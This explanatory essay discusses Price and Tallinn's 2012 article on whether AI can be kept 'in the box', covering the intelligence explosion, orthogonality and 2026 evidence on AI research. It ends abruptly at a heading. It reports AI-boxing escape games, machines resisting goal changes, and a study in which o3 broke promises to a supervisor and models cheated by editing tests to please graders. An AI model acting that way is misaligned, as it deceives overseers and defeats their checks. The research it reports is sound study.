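# "Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?": Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn's 2012 essay

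## Who wrote the essay, and what was it for?

"Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?" is an essay of about 1,650 words by the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It appeared in August 2012 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Price and Tallinn argue that machines may come to exceed human intelligence, that such machines might be indifferent to people, and that even a small chance of this calls for serious research. A closing note introduces Price, Tallinn and the astrophysicist Martin Rees as founders of a project to set up a research centre at Cambridge University on catastrophic risks from technology. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was then still a proposal. Its website now carries the opening of the essay under the title *AI — Can we keep it in the box?*, dated 5 August 2012.

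An existential risk is one that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Price (2013) explained in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that CSER's founders used the term more narrowly, to mean roughly catastrophic risks that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology, so asteroids and volcanoes fell outside the centre's focus. Narrow AI is limited to particular tasks, such as chess or speech recognition. Human-level AI would match people across the abilities that matter. Price and Tallinn write "strong AI" for anything at or above that level, while Tallinn's lectures of the same year use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would set off rapid improvement and leave human intelligence behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician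 and science-fiction writer, gave the name "technological singularity" to the point after which machine-driven progress makes the future unpredictable.

### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Tallinn came to the subject in 2007, when Skype had been sold and he had nothing in particular to do. He found an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, which predicted that superintelligent machines would end human civilisation. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, Tallinn then wrote a program to collect everything else Yudkowsky had published and spent most of a year reading it. After that he met Yudkowsky, began to fund research and started giving talks.

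He gave one of these talks on 30 August 2011 in Copenhagen, at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a physics organisation. A member of the audience wrote it up the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had told the conference that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he wished more of them would think about the danger. The blogger was not very worried, arguing that the road to AI would be far longer than Tallinn believed, and that a really intelligent species would understand that life takes time and resources to create and would not destroy it without a reason. In their essay the following year, Price and Tallinn directly countered the second argument by denying that intelligence brings human values with it.

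Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer and asked what he was working on. As Price told the story in the *New York Times* in January 2013, Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Two months earlier, in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the CSER project, Price had reported that Tallinn, in his "pessimistic moments", felt an AI accident was the *more* likely cause of death. Both versions are second-hand and neither explains the odds, so the remark is better evidence of how worried Tallinn was than of how large the risk is. Price already knew of the idea that AI might be dangerous, but he wrote that he had never met anyone who thought it so pressing, let alone anyone so down-to-earth in the software business.

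At the time Price was moving from Sydney to Cambridge, where he took up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy in October 2011. He kept his Sydney chair until September 2012, according to *Professor Huw Price*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, so he held both posts when the essay came out. He already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had been warning for years that technology might threaten human survival, though he worried mainly about biotechnology. Price thought he could help connect Rees and Tallinn, and their circles, and brought Tallinn to dinner at Trinity.

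Tallinn lectured in Cambridge on 1 February 2012. In April the project got its first notice on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. (The month comes from a later thread on the forum, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012).) The post, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, was little more than a link and a comment that the people were good but the output would depend hugely on whom they picked to run the place. Readers immediately began to argue over the involvement of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. One feared that the same few people would end up in every such organisation and share the same blind spots. Another thought the new centre would do almost nothing useful without someone like Bostrom. Tallinn lectured again in Sydney on 17 July, and the essay followed in August.

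The founders' use of the essay makes it fairly clear that they wanted it to explain to possible supporters why AI might be dangerous, as well as to inform the readers of a website. The Lifeboat Foundation, which gave Tallinn its 2012 award for his work on existential risks, carried a description of their project, then called the "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk". The founders were preparing a prospectus for a research centre and welcomed enquiries and offers of support. The description lists AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as possible sources of danger, and refers readers to Price and Tallinn's essay for "a brief introduction to the issues in the case of AI".

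### The Intelligence Stairway

Price and Tallinn recommend one lecture at the end of their essay, Tallinn's "The Intelligence Stairway". He gave versions of it in Cambridge, Vancouver and Sydney in the first seven months of 2012, the last less than three weeks before the essay appeared. The lecture is the closest thing there is to an earlier draft of the essay's argument.

The model is based on what Tallinn calls optimisation power, which amounts to the ability to control the future. CSaP (2012) gives the steps in its abstract of the Cambridge lecture. Evolution began four billion years ago, when physical systems that could copy themselves appeared on Earth. It eventually produced humans, whose optimisation power exceeded its own, and technological progress largely replaced evolution as the main force shaping the future. Tallinn sees a pattern in which a process produces an agent that then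 controls the future better than the process does. Technological progress is also a process, and if it produces computers smarter than their creators, those computers could do to human-driven progress what humans did to evolution. A machine-driven intelligence explosion would follow.

The pattern has only one completed case, in which evolution produced humans who then outran it, and the next case is the one the model is supposed to make plausible. Tallinn seems to have been aware of this, at least in the abstracts, where he phrases the final step as a question and continues with "if the answer is yes".

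In the lecture Tallinn went further, to a global ecological catastrophe, and did not persuade everyone in the audience. The technology writer John Naughton, who attended, described the evening in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?* He could list the steps of the stairway in order but could not follow the reasoning from the last one to environmental ruin. He wondered whether the machines would simply not care about global warming because they could survive it. His colleague Anil Madhavapeddy objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would look for better resources than the Earth's, for instance on the gas giants, and would be in no hurry. Madhavapeddy found it much easier to imagine a computer virus causing a disaster by mistake, without any advanced AI. Another listener found Tallinn's use of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as a sign of progress "way overblown", in Naughton's words.

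Six months later, the essay keeps the top of the stairway and drops most of the rest, including the four billion years and the terms "optimisation power" and "AGI". Machines still take over from people as the drivers of technological progress, now more concretely by writing better software than humans do. Humans still lose control of the planet, and Price and Tallinn explain the step that had puzzled Naughton by arguing that machines could ruin the environment for people without any hostility, much as people have ruined it for gorillas. They now use evolution to show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since it has already evolved, and to explain why human values are peculiar to animals with a history like ours. The essay is stronger because neither point depends on the stairway pattern.

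The essay also omits Tallinn's proposals for regulation and a safety protocol, and calls only for research into the safest strategies. In Cambridge he had suggested that AGI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program, and that perhaps 300 people in the world might be able to create it. Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, reported for the Centre for Science and Policy that he hoped for a policy to regulate against such accidents. In Vancouver he set out two ways of avoiding catastrophe. One was the "Friendly AI" approach, which the Sydney announcement describes as proving that the intelligence explosion will go well for humanity, and the other was to limit AI systems artificially to narrow domains. Tallinn (2012), in *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, called the second more pragmatic and wanted a "practical safety protocol" for developers.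 Price knew of both approaches, because he circulated them to Australian philosophers in June. Price (2012), in *Jaan Tallinn (Skype co-founder) on Catastrophic Risk, Sydney Ideas, 17 July*, also mentions a co-ordinated effort to "establish and enforce" the protocol.

Price and Tallinn may have held back an answer because they were asking for a research centre to study the question. The essay also shows, perhaps unintentionally, a difficulty with the second remedy, keeping AI to narrow tasks. Price and Tallinn treat the steady spread of narrow AI as evidence that machines are approaching the human level, and the domain that worries them most is computer programming, which is itself fairly narrow. A rule that kept AI to narrow tasks would therefore have to specify which tasks, and exclude some of the most useful ones, to do what Tallinn wanted from it.

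The essay takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, and the singularity and its opening joke from Vinge. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, Vinge answered "Yes, but only briefly". Price and Tallinn cite *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for a date. It considers how to copy a brain's structure in enough detail to run it as software. The only thorough treatment they recommend is *The Singularity* (2010), a paper by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. *The Singularity* starts from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. On a page that lists his *papers on AI and computation*, Chalmers describes the paper as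 an attempt to make the argument for a rapid explosion philosophically rigorous, whereas the essay gives the argument's conclusion with hardly any of the reasoning. The paper drew 26 commentaries, which suggests that philosophers found plenty to dispute.

### The box and the pessimists

The title is easy to misread because people who work on AI safety use "box" to mean confining an AI, either physically or by programming limits into it. By 2012 they were already debating whether a very intelligent system would talk or trick its way out. Yudkowsky had been running chat sessions since 2002 in which he played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He says he succeeded three times out of five, according to Popular Science. In 2012, Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong proposed isolating a superintelligence and letting it only answer questions.

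The box in the title is a suspicious package, the kind that police send a robot to inspect because it may hold a bomb. The essay opens and closes with that image. The only "boxes" in the body of the text are the skull-sized ones in which nature managed to put human intelligence. Price and Tallinn do not propose a way to confine an AI or consider whether confinement would work. They acknowledge that the comparison with a package is loose in one respect, because this one has not been delivered yet. Hundreds of developers and scientists are still putting it together, so Price and Tallinn think there may be time to make it safe.

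Price and Tallinn never say in their own voice that a catastrophe is likely, and they attribute most of the alarming material to other people. "Some commentators" think of AI as a suspicious package. From the middle of the essay on, "the pessimists" warn that computers might take charge of technological progress, call Good's "last invention" bad news and bring up the gorillas. Price and Tallinn write "we think" only once, near the end, to make the mild claim that people should stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction. But they do say in their own voice that machine ability seems destined to reach the human level, and that there is no reason to expect intelligent machines to share human values by default.

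The device suited Price and Tallinn, who were not equally worried. Price wrote in 2013 that he had yet to see a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, and added that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic. Price thought that intelligence might be about to escape the constraints of biology, and he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humans would survive the transition in reasonable shape. That view is enough to support a request for research, even without putting a number on the danger.

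## Why did Price and Tallinn expect machines to overtake human intelligence?

In the first half of their essay in The Conversation, Price and Tallinn argue that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. Their argument can be divided into four steps.

1. Nature has already produced human-level intelligence in an object the size of a skull, so anyone who thinks technology cannot do the same owes a reason.
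2. Computing power and narrow AI keep advancing while human ability stays where it is, so machines should eventually draw level.
3. Once machines write better software than people do, progress will run at the speed of machines.
4. Some trends point to the middle of this century.

### Brains and birds

By 2012, AI had been through several "AI winters", when funding and interest dried up because researchers had not delivered what they promised. Sceptics could cite this record, but Price and Tallinn answer that people could once have said the same about heavier-than-air flight, and that some refused to believe the Wright brothers had managed it. Birds were already proof that flight was possible, as brains are for intelligence.

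As an argument that human-level AI is possible, this is good. Chalmers gives a fuller version, in which evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. A sceptic would have to say that evolution needed something people cannot repeat, such as an enormous amount of luck. (Luck is harder to rule out than it looks, because only a planet where intelligence did evolve has anyone on it to wonder about the odds.)

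But the argument doesn't show when machines will match human intelligence. Birds were proof that flight was possible, yet they had flown for more than a hundred million years before the Wrights did. Price and Tallinn ask why technology could *never* reach the human level, so their argument doesn't challenge a sceptic who only says "not for centuries". Chalmers took the failed predictions more seriously. He thought their failure should change people's expectations, because many of them had not been obviously unreasonable. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

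Other sceptics think minds differ in kind from computers. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that engineers could in principle build machines that use the same processes as the brain. The philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect imitation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

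Price took a similar line in the *New York Times* in January 2013. Even if computers never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, he asked, why would they need to in order to control the Earth's environment better than people do? He then gave two more direct replies, which he called "the blow to the head" and "the blow from below". In the first, he repeated the argument from nature and admitted its limits. Biology might have hit some fundamental maximum, or working out how it got there might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, but Price would not bet his grandchildren on either.

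In a new argument, the blow from below, Price asks sceptics how far up the mountain of intelligence machines could get, whether to the level of our fishy ancestors or of the early mammals. Wherever sceptics draw the line, they have to say what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be. This works well against someone who thinks that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, because evolution moved in small steps and leaves few points where such a difference could have arisen. It works less well against someone who thinks that matching human intelligence is possible but very hard. It also assumes that machines gain abilities in the same order as animals did, and they have not. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could get around a house as well as a cat.

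### The fixed bar and the rising curve

Price and Tallinn picture human ability as a fixed level and machine ability as a steeply rising curve, and think the two "seem destined to intersect". If people are *G* times more capable than machines, and machine capability doubles every *d* years, machines catch up after *d* × log₂ *G* years. With a doubling every two years from 2012, machines close a thousandfold gap in about 20 years, or by 2032, since ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024. They close a millionfold gap in about 40 years, or by 2052. Misjudging the gap by a factor of a thousand therefore moves the date by only about 20 years, which makes the picture persuasive even though Price and Tallinn admit that they do not know how large the gap is.

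The argument works only if the doubling continues. A curve that starts at a thousandth of human ability, doubles every two years for eighteen years and then levels off would end at 512 thousandths, or about half of human ability. For those eighteen years, it would look exactly like a curve that goes on to pass human ability. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a real case of mistakenly assuming that growth will continue. A famous model published in 1960 predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept accelerating, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

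So Price and Tallinn also need to assume that human and machine ability can be measured on a single scale, and that machine ability does not stop growing before it reaches the human level.

Price and Tallinn expected computing power to keep growing partly because of Moore's law, by which the computing power that fits on a chip doubles every two years. In 2012 they saw "little sign" of it slowing down. According to Thorstad, by 2024 many forecasters expected it to end within the decade, and most of the others thought it already had. The industry had kept it going from 1971 to 2014 by spending vastly more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. AI developers got round the slowdown by using more chips. In autumn 2012, weeks after the essay, three researchers in Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics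 cards. By 2026 the largest AI companies were running data centres with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Price and Tallinn were too optimistic about chips, but they were right that the computing power behind AI would keep growing. It has grown much faster than doubling every two years.

More computing power doesn't bring a proportional increase in intelligence, though. Thorstad points out that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is a serious problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion, but a smaller one for the prediction that machines will overtake humans, because steady gains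 would still bring them to the human level, just later. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes what is supposed to happen afterwards.

Price and Tallinn's other evidence for growth is a list of fields in which machines had already "trumped human performance": chess, trivia games, flying, driving, financial trading, and the recognition of faces, speech and handwriting. They were right about chess and trivia but wrong about driving. Google's self-driving cars were still test vehicles in 2012, with a person ready to take the wheel, and no company offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel until about 2020. Price and Tallinn also thought that robot drivers might "completely rewire our economies in the next decade or so", but by 2022 they had not. Driverless taxis now work in a number of cities, so Price and Tallinn were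 right about the direction of progress. Their mistake about timing is still a problem for an argument based on a trend, because it dates one of the advances years too early.

### Better at what?

The premise that intelligence can be measured on a single scale is harder to defend. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) criticised the writer Sam Harris, who had made much the same argument as Price and Tallinn, for measuring people and machines on one such scale. It argued that the word "intelligence" covers several quite different things, of which fast computation is only one, so the claim that AI will keep getting better until it overtakes us leaves unclear what it will be getting better at.

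Price answered as a pragmatist: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Humans differ from other species in being much better at controlling their environment, so the question becomes whether machines might be better still. This avoids having to define intelligence, but some of the difficulty remains, because controlling an environment takes many abilities, and a machine could be far ahead of humans in some and behind in others.

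By 2026, AI had passed human performance on a long and growing list of benchmarks, but it still fell short on some everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI failed every task, so the scores are rising quickly. But there has been no single moment when AI overtook human intelligence, and people who date the crossing to different years may be looking at different tasks.

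Chalmers repairs the argument better than Price does, by replacing general intelligence with two narrower abilities. The first, such as programming, lets systems that have more of it build systems that have still more. The second is an ability that people care about and that increases along with the first. Price and Tallinn came close to this version when they said, in a parenthesis, that machines need to match people only in the domains that matter to technological progress. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and that it is easier to believe in an explosion in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy.

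### Software writing software

Good's ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at everything, including designing machines, so each machine could design a better one. Good therefore called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Price and Tallinn leave out this condition, which appears in an extract on the reading site Bookmate. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, also includes his claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

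Price and Tallinn say that once a machine is better than people at writing programs, the speed of progress shifts from that of human thought and communication to "the speed of silicon". The machine does not have to be better than people at everything for this to happen.

That phrase combines two ideas, which Hutter (2012) separates in *Can intelligence explode*. In a speed explosion machines think faster, and in an intelligence explosion they think better. Chalmers illustrates the first by supposing that processor speed doubles for every two years of design work, and that the designers themselves run on the processors they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. The laws of physics would stop the process well before infinity, but perhaps at a speed far above human thought.

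An intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th is over a hundred times as capable as the starting point. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Price and Tallinn do not discuss which of these cases is more likely.

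Chalmers defends proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design abilities were only a little above average, yet that small difference was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so they are harder to catch even for a cleverer angler. He also argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of it becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations could easily be part of that last tenth.

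The fishing argument is less decisive than it sounds. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, kept its pace for decades while research productivity fell, because companies kept adding researchers. If AI systems can do the research, adding researchers means running more copies. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the problems get harder, a quantitative question that philosophy cannot settle without data.

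On a plain reading of "software writing software", Price and Tallinn's scenario has arrived. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the new production code the company was adopting (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude*, 2026). Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, though engineers still had to approve the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

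The handover that Price and Tallinn expected has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. OpenAI still described people as "central to AI development". Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that, by Anthropic's own estimate, people also still led most of that company's AI research and development.

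Inventing new methods is harder for the models than writing code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

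Yet progress seems to be speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside and published its findings in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process that Good described.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

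These results can be reconciled. Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic implies that a process runs twice as fast if half of it becomes instantaneous and the other half does not change. AI could therefore double the pace of research by taking over much of the routine work while people still supply most of the ideas. To speed research up far more than that, AI would have to take over the ideas as well, and the models did badly at that. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example, that growth over one part of a curve does not show how the curve will continue, could also be raised against METR's finding. Still, a measured doubling at a leading laboratory is much better evidence than anyone had in 2012, and it favours Price and Tallinn's view.

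### Why the middle of the century?

Price and Tallinn give only one source for their date, Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation has a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology might reach, whereas AI has no clear measure of how far away success is. Price and Tallinn could not measure how far machines were from human intelligence, so they probably took a date from the one route that seemed to have milestones.

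The date was uncertain, since Sandberg and Bostrom call emulation "only a theoretical technology" and their roadmap a first draft. They assume that researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, if they knew enough about its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. On that assumption, the date depends on scanning, computing power and how much detail is necessary. If Moore's law held, they expected enough computing power for a network of spiking neurons by 2019, and for finer detail a decade or more later. No human brain had been emulated by the end of 2019. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated how the technology might develop and found a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all.

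Emulation also fits badly with the rest of the essay. As Chalmers notes, copying brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent, so emulation would bring machines to human-level intelligence, but another method would have to take them further. A faithful copy of a human brain would also presumably keep human values, so emulation seems unlikely to produce the indifferent machines that Price and Tallinn go on to worry about.

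Progress since 2012 has come from training neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but building them did not involve scanning one. Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes and doubted that anyone would succeed by writing an intelligent program directly. His view that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms has held up better than the emulation timetable.

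Mid-century was a typical guess in 2012 and for some years after. Thorstad cites two surveys of AI researchers published in 2016. The median answer in one gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and in the other a 50% chance within 40 years. Forecasts made after METR's report give much earlier dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Both extrapolations assume, as Price and Tallinn did, that growth does not stall. But even if progress slowed to a fraction of its present pace, human-level AI could come well before 2050.

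## Why would indifferent machines be dangerous, and does a small chance justify action?

Machines that outdid people at everything would be no threat if they shared human values, but Price and Tallinn saw no reason to think that they would by default. In The Conversation, they argued that love, happiness and even survival matter to people because of a particular evolutionary history, which people share with the higher animals but not with computer programs. Machines probably wouldn't hate anyone either, since hostility is also an animal emotion. Price and Tallinn worried instead that machines might be indifferent, and care about people as much as drivers care about the insects on their windscreens.

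### Would a cleverer machine know better?

The blogger who heard Tallinn speak in Copenhagen had assumed that a really intelligent species would not destroy life without a reason. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) later gave a more careful version of that thought in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They criticise the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their account, a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, meaning human intelligence to a greater degree, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can step back from their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds, so a machine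 that surpassed people in every respect should be able to do so too.

Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that the program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, yet could never work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

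Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the idea that other things matter more, but would reject it. A machine needs a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another, and a machine whose only goal is to win at Go has no standard except the number of games it wins. By that standard, the idea is false, and greater intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs. This reply assumes that no moral truths would motivate every sufficiently rational agent regardless of its goals, and Häggström leaves that question partly open. Still, it would be rash to count on machines discovering such truths. Müller and Cannon don't recommend it, and they conclude that the risk is worth investigating because the possible loss is so large.

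Price and Tallinn are more vulnerable to a simpler objection. If we have no reason to think that machines would share our values, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to think they wouldn't. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who write about AI risk for showing that alien goals are possible and then treating them as likely. To answer this objection, Price and Tallinn would have to add that human values are a small fraction of all possible goals, and that nothing in the way people build machines steers them toward those values.

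### Gorillas and corporations

Price and Tallinn use gorillas to show how indifference alone could harm us. Gorillas are dying out mainly because people control the environment in ways that are bad for them, and hostility has little to do with it. Machines that controlled the environment could harm people in the same way. Mountain gorillas have increased since the 1980s because some people decided to protect them. This supports the comparison, since their survival still depended on what the more powerful species happened to value.

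The comparison with gorillas doesn't explain why machines would take over the environment. People crowd out gorillas because they need farmland, timber and minerals, but machines have no obvious need for farmland. Price offered an explanation in the *New York Times* in 2013, using what he called "dumb optimizers". These machines have a simple goal, such as producing furniture, and work out that they could produce far more by taking over resources people need to survive. Häggström gives the general principle, known as instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, improving itself and acquiring resources will usually help a capable agent achieve its final goal, whatever that is. This also explains why a machine might defend itself even if, as Price and Tallinn say, it has no evolved desire to survive.

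Price and Tallinn also compare AI to corporations, which people sometimes complain are psychopaths unless humans keep them under control. They suggest that AI might be similar but much cleverer and faster. A company can poison a river without any malice towards the people downstream, because it is pursuing profit and their health does not appear in its accounts. This comparison is in one way better than the one with gorillas, since corporations are artificial and pursue goals that people gave them. But it is also more reassuring, because courts and regulators can punish a corporation, its employees can refuse orders or leak documents, and it needs people as workers and customers. A machine that could do all the work itself would be free of several of these restraints.

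The technology writer Nicholas Carr found the gorillas more discouraging than Price and Tallinn had intended, and if he is right, there isn't much point in a research centre. In *The last invention*, a 2012 post on his blog Rough Type, Carr quoted the passage and admitted that indifference had at first sounded like good news, because the universe is indifferent to us too and we are doing all right. But gorillas have had no luck influencing people, with whom they share an evolutionary history, so he asked why people should expect to influence machines that are cleverer than they are and share no such history.

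Price and Tallinn's essay contains an answer, though they did not present it as one. People are still building AI, whereas gorillas did not build us and had no say in what we would want. This is a good answer, but it holds only for a limited time. If Häggström is right, a machine that already has a goal will judge any proposed change by that goal and usually resist it, so people have to get the goals right while they can still change them. The answer also assumes that the people who build a machine can decide what it will pursue.

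### What trained models pursue

Today's language models learn first from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of love, promises, jealousy and arguments about fairness. In this respect, developers have had more help than Price and Tallinn expected. Although the models have no evolutionary history, they learn from the records of a species that has one. This weakens the claim that machines start out with nothing like human values, but it does not show that they will act on those values, because a model can describe kindness without pursuing it. Developers then train the models further by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

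A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that favored one thing and company leaders who favored the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy followed the grader's preferences as described in its own documents, the model was seeking reward.

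The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. They started with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. As training went on, the model chose the grader's preference more often, while its choices between users, company leaders and EU law changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues then tested a preference that matters. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model did this.

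| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% does not mean the documents taught the late version to lie, because it had broken its promise about as often before seeing any of them. Its behavior changed much more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept its promise nine times out of ten.

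Højmark and colleagues got a similar result with two models that the research group Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in the version that cheated. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. But Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of it elsewhere. In Anthropic's test of its model Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found traces of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about one.

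Price and Tallinn did not foresee a machine like the late version of o3, which had a strong tendency to please whoever marked its work. That tendency is neither a human value in their sense nor the goal of a furniture machine. Still, it supports their premise, since a model trained on a vast amount of human writing put its score before its promise. The comparison with corporations also looks rather good. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that fully controlled their emissions only when it detected an official test. But breaking a promise about an editing tool is very different from taking control of the planet, and the experiment is little evidence of how likely a takeover is.

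### The suspicious package

Price and Tallinn argue that caution about AI would be sensible even if people had good reason to think the risk very small. They compare it to the way police treat suspicious packages. Very few turn out to be bombs, but police still send in a bomb-disposal robot. With AI, they add, nobody at present has good reason to think the risk is even that small.

The argument uses expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. One chance in ten million of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. In practice there would almost certainly be no deaths, and otherwise there would be eight billion, but the figure lets us compare this risk with others. It also gives a rough value for research. A research programme that reduced the probability by a tenth would save 80 expected lives, not counting the future generations who would otherwise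 never be born.

The package is not an ideal comparison, because police know roughly how often packages contain bombs and can soon use a robot to find out whether this one does, and neither is true of AI. In 2013 Price borrowed a better comparison from Tallinn, who likens work on catastrophic risk to wearing a seat belt. Wearing one makes sense even though an accident is unlikely and seat belts occasionally make injuries worse. Price added that many people don't buckle up in taxis, perhaps because caution isn't cool or because they don't want to hurt the driver's feelings, and thought that worrying about catastrophes might have the same image problem.

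### "Big bang, low bar"

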